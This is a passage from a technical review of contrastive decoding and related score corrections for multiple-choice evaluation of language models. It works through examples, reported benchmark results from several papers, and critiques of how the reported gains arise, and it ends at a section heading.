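Here is the formula applied to the running example, with β = 0.5 and two invented weak models. The corrected probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

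| | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | A |
| Weak model that prefers A | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| Strong model corrected with it | 0.369 | 0.406 | 0.127 | 0.098 | B |
| Weak model that prefers B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | B |
| Strong model corrected with it | 0.453 | 0.321 | 0.127 | 0.098 | A |

The right answer is B, so subtracting the scores of the weak model that rates A higher corrects the strong model's mistake. The weak model that rates B higher gets the question right by itself, but subtracting its scores makes the strong model more confident in the wrong answer.

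The margins explain both results. If the strong model's score for A exceeds its score for B by *m*, and the weak model's by *w*, the corrected margin is

$$m + \beta\,(m - w)$$

The correction reduces A's lead only if the weak model favours A over B more strongly than the strong model does. To put B ahead, *w* must be larger than (1 + 1/β)*m*, which is 3*m* at β = 0.5. Here *m* is 0.13, so the weak model has to give A at least 1.5 times B's probability. The weak model that prefers A gives it 1.8 times B's probability, which is enough to put B ahead.

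Any of the four options could win if the weak model gave it a low enough probability. For instance, D could win if the weak model gave it a probability of 0.001, even though the strong model ranks D last.

Choosing a weak model is even harder with letter scoring, because small models often perform at chance level with letters, and models of different sizes in one family can favour different letters. A weak model's 0.45 for A may then reflect a letter preference that the strong model doesn't share, and subtracting it would make the strong model less likely to choose A for a reason unrelated to the question.

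### True beliefs that both models share

If the two models favor A over B equally strongly, O'Brien and Lewis's formula leaves the margin unchanged. But if the weak model favors the right answer more strongly than the strong model does, the formula can select a wrong one. Suppose the right answer is A, the strong model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.30, and the weak model gives them 0.85 and 0.05. At β = 0.5, the formula selects B, although both models give A the higher probability.

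A weak model can give the obvious answer a higher probability than a strong model does, because the strong model also gives some probability to less obvious answers. Subtracting the weak model's scores can then rank a worse answer first, an error that *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) calls "obvious blindness". In the paper's example, the clues in a question point to bees. Both models give "bees" a high probability, but only the strong one also gives "invertebrates" a substantial probability. The subtraction therefore ranks "invertebrates" first, although many invertebrates can't fly. The cutoff can't prevent this error if the strong model gives both answers enough probability to pass it.

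Chang and colleagues also offer an explanation of why the method often works. If a token's logit changes along a straight line as the logarithm of model size grows, the contrast extends that line to a larger, imaginary model. In the notation of O'Brien and Lewis, the imaginary model's size is

$$\text{size}_s \times \left(\frac{\text{size}_s}{\text{size}_w}\right)^{\beta}$$

For a strong model with 65 billion parameters and a weak one with 1.5 billion, this gives about 430 billion parameters at β = 0.5 and 2.8 trillion at β = 1. The trend may not stay linear over such a distance. On an easy question, the small model's probability for the right answer may already be close to its limit, and the line then leads in the wrong direction.

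To correct for this, Chang and colleagues trained the weak model so that the contrast would follow a curve that levels off. With a strong Pythia model of 6.9 billion parameters and a weak one of 70 million, accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 65.8% for the strong model alone, 67.1% for the ordinary contrast and 68.5% for the contrast with the retrained weak model.

### Steering a written answer or ranking fixed ones

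Contrastive decoding was originally designed to steer a model as it generates text. Each chosen token becomes part of the input to both models, so changing one token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a different answer. In a ranking task, the answers already exist and the evaluator only computes a corrected score for each. Better results in generation therefore don't imply better results in ranking, or vice versa.

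Steering compares the two models token by token, which is easiest if they share a tokenizer. Ranking doesn't require matching tokenizers, because the evaluator can take each model's total log-probability for the whole answer and combine the two totals.

If the evaluator applies the cutoff to every token when ranking answers, a single unusual word eliminates the whole answer, even a correct one such as "whirlpool bath". O'Brien and Lewis set α to 0.1 unless they say otherwise, and they mention no exception for ranking.

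Critics have argued that in some applications the cutoff produces all of the gains. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) and *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) studied contrastive methods for models that describe images. They attribute the gains to the removal of unlikely tokens, which makes random sampling behave more like always taking the most probable token. This can't explain most of O'Brien and Lewis's gains on written answers, because they usually took the top token, which a cutoff by itself never removes.

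### Results by benchmark

O'Brien and Lewis ranked fixed answers with LLaMA-65B, a model from 2023, and subtracted the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. They used answer-text scoring with a correction for length and no solved examples. These are the accuracies:

| Benchmark | Strong model alone | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 79.1% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
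| ARC-Challenge | 56.1% | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| BoolQ | 84.2% | 84.3% | 84.1% |
| HellaSwag | 84.2% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| PIQA | 82.6% | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| Social IQa | 52.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| WinoGrande | 77.3% | 77.8% | 76.5% |
| MMLU | 63.5% | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| Average as printed | 72.4% | 74.9% | 74.5% |
| Average of the eight scores | 72.4% | 73.5% | 73.1% |

The printed averages overstate the benefit. The averages for the two contrastive settings match the benchmark scores only if MMLU, one of the lower scores, is left out, but the average for the strong model alone includes it. Over all eight benchmarks, the gain at β = 0.5 is 1.1 points, not the 2.5 points calculated from the printed averages.

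More than three quarters of that gain comes from HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. The MMLU score barely changed. On OpenBookQA, which O'Brien and Lewis tested separately as a measure of factual recall, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 57.8%. The drop on ARC-Easy at β = 1 would be expected if the method penalises correct answers that the small model also scores highly, since a small model is more likely to answer easy questions correctly.

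### Why HellaSwag may suit the method

The largest gain is on *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark built in an unusual way. The right endings come from human-written captions and how-to articles. The original GPT, a small language model, generated the wrong endings, and Zellers and colleagues kept the ones that another model could not easily distinguish from human writing.

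A small language model probably assigns high probability to text that another small model wrote. Subtracting its score may therefore lower the scores of wrong endings because a small model wrote them, whether or not they fit the passage. Li and colleagues' measurements on Wikipedia text are consistent with this. The strong model's average log-probability per token was higher for passages sampled from a model (−2.93) than for human-written ones (−3.20). After subtracting the weak model's score, the human-written text scored slightly higher (0.62 against 0.59).

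Models can also answer many HellaSwag questions without the passage. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) removed the passage or replaced it with filler text, and about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Qwen2.5-32B was right on about 84% of the questions with the passage and 62% without it, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the texts, and it found language errors in 24.1% of the right endings and in the wrong endings of 68.6% of the questions.

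This evidence does not prove that the gain of 3.8 points is an artefact. An evaluator could test that explanation by repeating the contrast without the passages. If the gain stayed as large, it would have little to do with common sense. The gain on ARC-Challenge needs a different explanation, because that test's wrong options come from school science questions.

### The weak model's size, β and chain of thought

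Most of the evidence on how to choose the weak model comes from written answers. O'Brien and Lewis used GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and had LLaMA-65B write out its reasoning. With β at 0.5, its accuracy depended heavily on the model they subtracted:

| Weak model | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, after 130 billion training tokens | 57.0% |
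| 7 billion parameters, after 300 billion training tokens | 56.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, fully trained | 49.9% |

Subtracting the scores of a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model made the results slightly worse, but subtracting those of copies from earlier in its training helped. The weak model apparently has to lack the skill in question, but it can also be too weak. When Li and colleagues subtracted the scores of a model that looks only at the previous two words, the text got worse because that model's mistakes had little in common with the strong model's.

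The best strength varies with the task. On GSM8K, the strong model alone scored 51.0%. Subtracting the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores raised accuracy to 57.7% at β = 0.25 but lowered it to 44.6% at β = 1. On HellaSwag, β = 1 gave the best result in the table. An evaluator who chooses β for each benchmark by its accuracy on that benchmark is tuning on the test data.

On GSM8K the method helped consistently only with chain-of-thought prompting, possibly because the strong model has little skill for the contrast to amplify when it doesn't write out its reasoning. Even with this prompting, the method didn't help on MATH, a much harder set. On GSM8K it also helped when LLaMA-65B wrote 20 solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer, raising accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0%. Because these solutions were randomly sampled, the cutoff could have contributed to the gain, but O'Brien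 and Lewis found that the cutoff alone brought no such improvement.

In *Speculative Contrastive Decoding*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested both formulas with Llama 2 models of 70 and 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 64.2% to 64.4% with the plain difference and 64.9% with the version that keeps the strong model's score. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it rose from 28.7% to 37.2% and 33.5%, respectively. They chose the settings separately for each task, so part of these gains may come from tuning.

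### Little evidence from current models

O'Brien and Lewis's ranking results are for models from 2023, and later work has mostly had other goals. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (2025) subtracts several weak models at once, but its strong models are still GPT-2 and OPT. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts versions of a model from before and after instruction training to generate training data.

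*Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses newer models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, but mainly to make the method faster. In answers to GSM8K and MMLU questions, the two models' probabilities for the winning token differed by a factor of less than 2.7 at 81.1% of positions. At β = 0.5, the contrast therefore usually changes that token's score by less than 0.5, which can overturn only fairly close decisions. We can infer little from this about total scores for whole answers, where small differences can add up. It is not known whether the gains on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge would recur with a model from 2026.

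### One score from two models

O'Brien and Lewis compare LLaMA-65B's corrected score of 88.0% on HellaSwag with the published scores of Llama 2 (85.3%), GPT-3.5 (85.5%) and PaLM 2-L (86.8%). The correction raised LLaMA-65B from 84.2%, the lowest score of the four, to the highest, but the other three models' scores were not corrected. If PaLM 2-L also gained 3.8 points from subtracting a weaker model's scores, it would score 90.6%.

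The comparison is reasonable if the question is which system gives the best answers, because the second model is then part of the system. O'Brien and Lewis estimate that it added only about 3% to the computation for written answers. The increase is larger when the models are closer in size. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, each step took 7.0 milliseconds for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and another 3.8 for one with 1 billion.

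The 88.0% is much weaker evidence of what LLaMA-65B knows. In the running example, a strong model with fixed probabilities can be right or wrong depending on the weak model it is paired with, so the score measures the pair. Even if the weak model is unlikely to know much that the strong one doesn't, the contrast does more than bring out knowledge the strong model already has. The weak model's mistakes add information about which options are tempting for poor reasons. On HellaSwag, its scores may also indicate which endings a machine wrote.

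Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, show how much a second model can contribute. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on right answers and another on wrong answers, then ranked the options by the difference between the two copies' log-probabilities:

| Scores from | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 83.2% |
| Copy trained on right answers | 66.3% | 84.7% |
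| Difference between the two copies | 81.2% | 96.3% |

On ARC-Challenge, increasing the number of wrong answers used in training from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points. Hamdan and Yuret argue that so few wrong answers can't teach a model the missing science, so Mistral-7B must already have had the knowledge. That is plausible for ARC, but on HellaSwag the copy trained on wrong answers had seen thousands of machine-written endings and could have learned to recognise them. The pair scored 96.3% on HellaSwag, above the 95.6% that Zellers and colleagues measured for people. Because the pair can't easily write text, a user who asked Mistral-7B the same questions wouldn't get these answers.

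A comparison within one model family is more informative. Chang and colleagues compared Pythia-6.9B, corrected with the 70-million-parameter model, with an uncorrected Pythia-12B. The corrected model was more accurate on three of five tests, including CommonsenseQA (67.1% against 66.0%), and less accurate on ARC (69.9% against 71.9%). The comparison used the best correction strength for each test, which favours the corrected model. Even so, on these tests the correction helped roughly as much as using a model nearly twice the size.

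To compare what different models know, an evaluator would have to correct the scores of all of them, and there is no neutral way to do so. If each model is paired with the smallest member of its own family, the size gaps differ, and some families have no small member. An evaluator ranking fixed answers can use the same weak model for all of them, but Chang and colleagues warn against pairing models trained on different texts. The contrast would then also exaggerate differences between the training texts. For example, if the weak model's texts mention one politician far more often than the strong model's do, the correction favours that politician's rival, whatever the question. An evaluator who reports a contrastive score should therefore also report the uncorrected score, the weak model used and the value of β.

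## Contrasting two inputs or two layers of the same model

An evaluator who has no suitable weaker model can get the second set of scores from the model under test, either by running it again on an altered input, such as a question without its passage, or by reading a prediction from one of its earlier layers. Researchers developed these methods mainly to reduce hallucinations (false or unsupported statements in a model's answers), but often test them by having the model choose between fixed options.

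| Method | Main scores | Subtracted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | Question with a passage | Question alone |
| Visual contrastive decoding | Question with a clear image | Question with a noisy image |
| DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) | Final layer | An earlier layer |

Each method relies on an assumption about where errors come from. Without the passage, a model can only answer from memory, so subtracting the scores it produces without the passage should make it follow the passage more closely. When noise hides most of an image, the model should guess based on which objects usually appear together, such as chairs around a table, and subtracting the scores from the noisy image should remove those guesses. DoLa's assumption is that factual knowledge enters mostly in the later layers, so the right answer should gain more probability than a wrong one between an earlier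 layer and the last.

The same experiments include two variants of visual contrastive decoding. Instruction contrastive decoding keeps the image but puts a misleading instruction before the question. Self-introspective decoding keeps only the parts of the image with low attention weights in the early layers.

### The same subtraction as PMI and contextual calibration

The methods that alter the input use the strong-weak formula from the previous section, with the altered input *x′* in place of the weak model. A little algebra separates the raw score from the correction:

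$$(1+\beta)\log P(a \mid x) - \beta \log P(a \mid x') = \log P(a \mid x) + \beta\,\bigl[\log P(a \mid x) - \log P(a \mid x')\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the gain, or how much more likely the answer becomes when the model has the full input. If *x′* is a blank prompt such as "Answer:", the gain is the PMI score. If the options are labels and *x′* contains "N/A" instead of the question, the gain is the score that contextual calibration uses. Both methods rank options by the gain alone, whereas the contrast adds β times the gain to the raw score.

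Dividing the left side by 1 + β doesn't change the order of the options:

$$\log P(a \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\log P(a \mid x')$$

At β = 1, the contrast therefore subtracts half the log-probability under the altered input, and it approaches the full subtraction of PMI and contextual calibration as β grows. In the running example, the full subtraction with a label prior of 0.34, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20 changed the choice from A to B. With the same numbers, the contrast makes this change only if β is above about 0.62, so the choice is A at β = 0.5 and B at β = 1.

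The factor 1 + β also makes the probabilities more extreme, as a temperature of 1/(1 + β) would, so an evaluator who wants to use them as confidences has to calibrate them again.

With fixed labels such as "Yes" and "No", each label's gain can be split into its average over all questions and each question's deviation from that average. The average adds the same offset to the label's score on every question, so it amounts to option debiasing. Only the deviation can depend on the details of a particular image or passage. To find out which part improves accuracy, an evaluator can replace each label's gain with its average and score the answers again.

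### A shift toward "Yes"

Much of the evidence for the image methods came from POPE, a set of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer is "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the rest. The "No" questions ask about absent objects that are random, popular, or adversarial, meaning that they often appear alongside the objects in the image.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* examined what the noisy image contributes. The table shows two of its tests with LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images. The model always gave its more probable answer (greedy decoding). COCO and GQA are collections of images.

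| | COCO, random objects: accuracy | "Yes" answers | GQA, adversarial objects: accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Noisy image alone | 76.7% | 28.2% | 71.5% | 41.3% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |

The noise hid objects that were there rather than making the model invent new ones, so the model answered "No" more often. Subtracting the scores from the noisy images therefore moved the final answers toward "Yes". This helped on the COCO questions, where the model had said "Yes" too rarely, and hurt on the GQA questions, where it had already said "Yes" too often.

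If the shift explains the gains, other ways of producing more "Yes" answers should work as well. The study tried two. One added an instruction to answer "Yes" if possible, and the other changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. These are the accuracies on COCO, averaged over the three kinds of absent object:

| Model | Uncorrected | Visual contrastive decoding | Instruction to say "Yes" | Near-ties become "Yes" |
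|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 85.7% | 86.8% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat-7B | 85.2% | 86.4% | 86.1% | 86.8% |

The rule for near-ties beat visual contrastive decoding for all three models, and on each kind of object separately. On the other two image collections, GQA and A-OKVQA, visual contrastive decoding lowered the accuracy of the two LLaVA models in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. The two tricks mostly lowered it too. Testing on COCO therefore favoured methods that add "Yes" answers.

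### What the cutoff adds under random sampling

The gains look more consistent in experiments that sample each answer according to its probability. The image methods also use the plausibility cutoff from the previous section. In one example, LLaVA gave "No", the right answer, a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Random sampling would pick "Yes" about once in 11 attempts. A cutoff at a tenth of the top probability, or 9.12%, just excludes "Yes" and makes the right answer certain.

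*The Mirage of Performance Gains* measured the cutoff's effect by applying it without any contrast. Across nine combinations of model and question type on GQA, visual contrastive decoding raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 points over plain sampling, and the cutoff alone raised it by 1.4. By these figures, the cutoff accounts for about 70% of the improvement, although the paper attributes nearly all of it to the cutoff. The shift toward "Yes" could explain some of the remainder.

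Greedy decoding was more accurate than either the cutoff or visual contrastive decoding. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B on random objects in GQA, accuracy was 83.8% with plain sampling, 85.4% with the cutoff, 86.6% with visual contrastive decoding and 89.4% with greedy decoding. An evaluator who compares option scores already picks the highest one, so the cutoff can't improve their accuracy.

### Replacing the contrast with a constant or with noise

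*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* carried out the averaging test on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. For each method, it calculated the average change in the log-odds of "Yes" and applied that same number to every question:

| Method | Uncorrected | With the contrast | With its average instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | 85.5% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
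| Instruction contrastive decoding | 85.5% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 85.5% | 85.9% | 86.4% |

For two of the three methods, accuracy rose when the correction no longer depended on the image. A constant of about 0.85 gave the highest accuracy, 86.9%. That figure is slightly optimistic because the constant was chosen on the test questions, but the averages in the table were not tuned for accuracy. On this test, a single offset for "Yes" was at least as useful as running the model a second time on every question.

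The study also compared LLaVA-v1.5-7B's 257 wrong "Yes" answers with its 3,453 correct ones. A useful correction would lower the log-odds of "Yes" for the wrong answers. Visual contrastive decoding raised them by an average of 3.32, compared with 3.60 for the correct answers, and moved 96.5% of the wrong answers further toward "Yes". Ranking the "Yes" answers by how far the method moved them toward "No" identifies the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.523, close to chance.

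The model's internal activity contained the information needed for a better correction. A simple classifier trained on that activity could tell whether the object was present, and an artificial correction based on the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.885. Much of this information was also present in the run with the noisy image, so the subtraction partly cancelled it. Self-introspective decoding did better than the other methods, with an AUROC of 0.691, but like them, it raised the log-odds of "Yes" in both groups.

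For image captions, the study used LLaVA-v1.5-7B to describe 500 COCO images. It kept the cutoff but replaced the contrastive adjustment with random numbers that had the same mean and standard deviation. The table gives the share of captions that mention an absent object and the share of mentioned objects that are absent, and lower is better for both.

| Procedure | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among those mentioned |
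|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% | 17.3% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 17.4% |
| Noise matched to it | 51.4% | 14.1% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8% | 15.0% |
| Noise matched to it | 51.5% | 15.0% |
| Cutoff alone | 53.4% | 16.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 13.9% |

Replacing the contrast with noise did not worsen the results. There is no obvious reason for noise to beat the cutoff alone, so gaps of about two points may be chance, but visual contrastive decoding did almost six points worse than the noise that replaced its contrast. The noise test covers only one model. On a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the study compared the contrast directly with the cutoff. With visual contrastive decoding, 28.8% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 23.5% with the cutoff alone and 22.8% with greedy decoding.

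In the study's analysis of the ten most probable tokens at each step, self-introspective decoding with LLaVA raised the scores of 58.7% of real objects and lowered those of 61.2% of absent ones, as a contrastive method is meant to do. None of the other eight combinations of model and method showed this pattern clearly.

### DoLa and the length of TruthfulQA answers

DoLa contrasts two stages of one run. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and the last step turns the final layer's output into probabilities for the next token. Applying that step to an earlier layer's output shows which token the model would predict at that point. At each token, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. Every token that passes the cutoff then gets the score

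$$\log q_{\text{final}}(y) - \log q_{\text{earlier}}(y)$$

where *q* is the probability at each layer. This is the gain without the raw score, so the cutoff is the only thing that stops an implausible token from winning.

DoLa's reputation rests largely on its results on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The original evaluation scored each answer by adding up DoLa's differences between two layers over the answer's tokens, as if they were log-probabilities. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found in *Steering off Course* that, unlike log-probabilities, these differences were positive, so every extra token raised an answer's total. On several questions, the longest answer is the right one. Applying a log-softmax at each token before adding up the scores turns them back into log-probabilities.

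To see how much length alone could achieve, Da Silva and colleagues left out the earlier layer altogether. They shifted the final layer's logits so that none was negative, added 20 to each, and summed them without the softmax. Every extra token then adds at least 20 to an answer's score. The table gives the share of questions on which the single right answer scored highest:

| Model | Uncorrected | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Length bonus, no earlier layer |
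|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 25.7% | 31.8% | 31.6% | 31.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 22.5% | 26.1% | 29.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.5% | 28.9% | 32.1% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.0% | 31.7% | 33.2% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 31.6% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 25.1% | 25.1% | 31.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 44.2% | 39.2% | 40.2% | 40.4% |

The length bonus beat DoLa without softmax for every model in the table, although it contains no information about which answer is true. Of the ten models in the study, only Llama 1 and Pythia gained clearly from DoLa with the softmax. The original DoLa results came only from Llama 1 models. Da Silva and colleagues tried several layer ranges and cutoffs and reported the most accurate combination, which favours DoLa.

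Even the gain for Llama 1 depends on the settings. It appeared when Da Silva and colleagues removed the cutoff, but at the usual cutoff of 0.1, accuracy was 25.5%, slightly below the uncorrected 25.7%. On FACTOR, a test of picking the factually correct continuation of a news text, Llama 1 7B improved from 58% to 63%. Pythia fell from 51% to 48%, and most other models changed by at most one point.

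Da Silva and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the models they examined, where the probabilities of right and wrong answers were both very low in the early layers and started to rise at the same late layer. If an earlier layer gives all the options about the same score, subtracting those scores leaves the order of the options unchanged. This is consistent with the four models in the table whose accuracy hardly changed.

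### Choosing the layer by attention

More recent work reports better results from contrasting layers. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, keep DoLa's subtraction but choose the earlier layer by its attention weights, which determine how much each previous token contributes to the current prediction. They tried the layer whose weights differ most from the final layer's, the one with the most spread-out weights, and the one with the most concentrated weights. They compared all three with ordinary scoring and DoLa on ten models of 2.6 to 65 billion parameters.

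For Llama 1 7B on TruthfulQA questions with several right answers, choosing the layer with the most concentrated weights raised the share of probability on right answers to 62.8%, compared with 56.5% for DoLa and 40.4% without correction. DoLa was slightly more accurate at picking the single best answer (34.6% against 33.4%), and on that measure it was best or tied for best on seven of the ten models. The new ways of choosing a layer therefore mostly changed how the scores were spread over the right answers.

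Sakai and colleagues also report gains from DoLa itself on models where Da Silva and colleagues found none. For example, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.1%. Sakai and colleagues follow DoLa's original evaluation protocol, so a preference for long answers may explain part of the gains. An evaluator could check this by adding the length bonus as another baseline.

Their results on FACTOR are mixed. With the most widely spread weights, Llama 1 7B's accuracy on the Wikipedia part rose from 58.3% to 62.6%, half a point above DoLa. But for Gemma 2 2B on news texts, the attention-based methods lowered accuracy from 67.7% to between 44.0% and 52.7%, and DoLa lowered it to 46.5%.

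Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, use the layers without subtracting one layer's scores from another's. Their basic method generates several candidate continuations *a* and gives each the score

$$\log P(a \mid x) - \lambda D(a)$$

where λ sets the strength and *D* measures how much the model's internal representation of *a* changes across its middle layers. The idea is that a model's representation of a fact it knows should stay stable there. This penalty can differ for every answer and every question.

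They tested it on Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, against greedy decoding, DoLa and two other methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether written answers to TruthfulQA were true and informative. For Llama 3.1 8B, a variant with a larger penalty for less likely continuations beat greedy decoding by 12.4 points on the combined score. It beat DeCoRe, which contrasts the model with a copy of itself that has some attention heads switched off, by only 1.6 points. DeCoRe therefore beat greedy decoding by almost 11 points, which a cutoff can't explain. The result is for generated text and depends on one model's judgement, so it is weak evidence about ranking fixed options.

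### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

Context-aware decoding has better support, because a passage can change which answer is right. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from Qwen3-8B. In one, an edited passage states that most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1971, and context-aware decoding changed the model's answer from 1922 to 1971. In the other, the question is how many games in a row a basketball team won. The passage mentions the "two longest winning streaks" and then gives the longest as 111 games. Context-aware decoding changed the model's correct answer, 111, to "two".

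Invented probabilities show how the same formula can produce both results at β = 0.5:

| Answer | With the passage | Without it | Gain | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.47 | −0.93 |
| 1971 (follows the passage) | 0.40 | 0.01 | 3.69 | 0.93 |
| 111 (follows the passage) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.42 |
| two | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.71 | 0.15 |

The answer 111 has a small gain because the model already gave it a high probability without the passage, so the subtraction penalises a right answer for already being likely. Lee and colleagues' measurements fit this account. When the passage contained the model's original answer, context-aware decoding lowered scores most where the model was also likely to give that answer without the passage.

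The Accept-or-Repair method applies the contrast only where it seems necessary. The model first answers normally, and a program keeps the answer if its words occur in the passage. Otherwise, the program tries context-aware decoding and then a second contrast, which subtracts the scores the model gives when told to ignore the passage. The program also rejects a replacement that repeats the model's answer from memory if the passage supports a different answer.

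Lee and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. NQ-Swap replaces the right answer in a passage with another name or date. FaithEval has multiple-choice questions about passages that support a false answer, and choosing that answer counts as correct. FaithEval is scored by accuracy, and the other tests are scored by word overlap with the expected answer.

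| Method | NQ-Swap | FaithEval | Average of these two | Average of three tests with ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 56.9 | 63.6 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Instruction to use only the passage | 60.3 | 64.8 | 62.5 | 74.6 |
| Context-aware decoding | 62.4 | 73.7 | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 65.2 | 80.4 | 72.8 | 77.0 |

Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on the altered passages but lost 2.1 on the ordinary ones. Accept-or-Repair improved results on both. On ordinary passages, it changed only 4 of 24,639 right answers to wrong ones, whereas context-aware decoding changed 12.2% of them.

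Part of this improvement comes from checking answers rather than from the contrast. Plain sampling averaged 67.5 over altered and ordinary passages, and Accept-or-Repair averaged 74.9. When Lee and colleagues replaced the contrastive repairs with new answers sampled under an instruction to use only the passage, the average was 71.9. The contrast therefore contributed about 3 of the 7.4 points, whereas the image methods failed this kind of control.

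Applying context-aware decoding to every answer is less reliable. It lowered the same average from 68.6 to 60.1 for OLMo-2-13B and from 67.9 to 64.2 for Yi-1.5-9B. In a separate test of four models with greedy decoding, it raised the average only from 66.6 to 67.3, while the simple instruction raised it to 68.3 and Accept-or-Repair to 73.9.

The tests also suit a method that looks for answers in the passage. NQ-Swap removes the original answer from the passage, so a memorised answer will almost always fail the check. On FaithEval, the program compares the words of each option with the passage and can block the letter the model would choose from memory. One question asks which of four things would most likely form a fossil, and the passage emphasises minerals. Qwen3-14B chose "a bone", but after the program blocked that letter, it chose "a mineral", which FaithEval counts as right. "A bone"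 would be the right answer on an ordinary science test, so a higher FaithEval score shows that the model follows the passage more closely but does not measure its knowledge of fossils.

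## Whether corrected scores measure competence better

A correction can make a score a better measure of one ability and a worse measure of another. In the running example, competence could mean that the model knows the Earth's core is mostly iron, so that its scores favour "iron" once any preference for the letter A is removed. It could also mean that the model chooses iron whatever the order of the options, or that it writes "iron" when asked the question without options.

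A model can have the first ability without the second. Khan and colleagues' 4-bit model answered A in all four orderings of one question, although its average probability was highest for the correct text. A model may also pick "iron" from a list of four options but write "magma" when given no list.

### A model that guesses A

Accuracy can rise or fall without any change in these abilities. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and says A on the rest. If the four letters are right equally often among the questions it doesn't know, a quarter of its guesses are right, and it scores 70%. A correction that spreads the guesses evenly over the letters also gives 70%. The result changes only if the answer key is uneven:

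| Share of the unknown answers that are A | Score when every guess is A | Score when guesses are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 70% |
| 25% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 76% | 70% |

Removing a preference unrelated to the questions raises the model's score by six points in the first row and lowers it by six in the last, although the model's competence is 60% in every row.

Evaluators sometimes adjust for guessing by subtracting the chance level from the score and dividing by the distance from chance to a perfect score. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest. If a quarter of its guesses are right, it scores 70%, and the adjustment correctly gives (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. If 40% of its guesses are right, it scores 76%, and the adjustment gives 68%, which is too high because the formula only corrects for guessing at the chance rate.

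On a balanced test, then, any accuracy gain beyond luck has to come from questions where the model had some evidence. Suppose the model leans towards one of the answer texts on half of the unknown questions, but its preference for A overrides this. If the lean is right half the time, removing the preference gives 60% from known questions, 10% from these and 5% from guesses on the rest, or 75% in total. Without such a lean, accuracy should stay the same. This would explain why RBCorr sharply reduced label bias on MMLU's science questions with almost no change in accuracy.

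A score can also become more faithful while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses A on the rest. It scores 100% if every right answer is moved to A, and 60% if every right answer is moved to B. If its guesses were spread evenly across the options, it would score 70% both times.

Accuracy on one test is therefore not enough to show whether a correction helped. Stability isn't enough either, because Ok and colleagues found that combining two orders made some answers stable but wrong. Evidence from outside the test is more useful. A faithful score should be near chance on questions that have no answer, rank models in a way that other evidence supports, and agree with what the models write.

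### Questions made of random words

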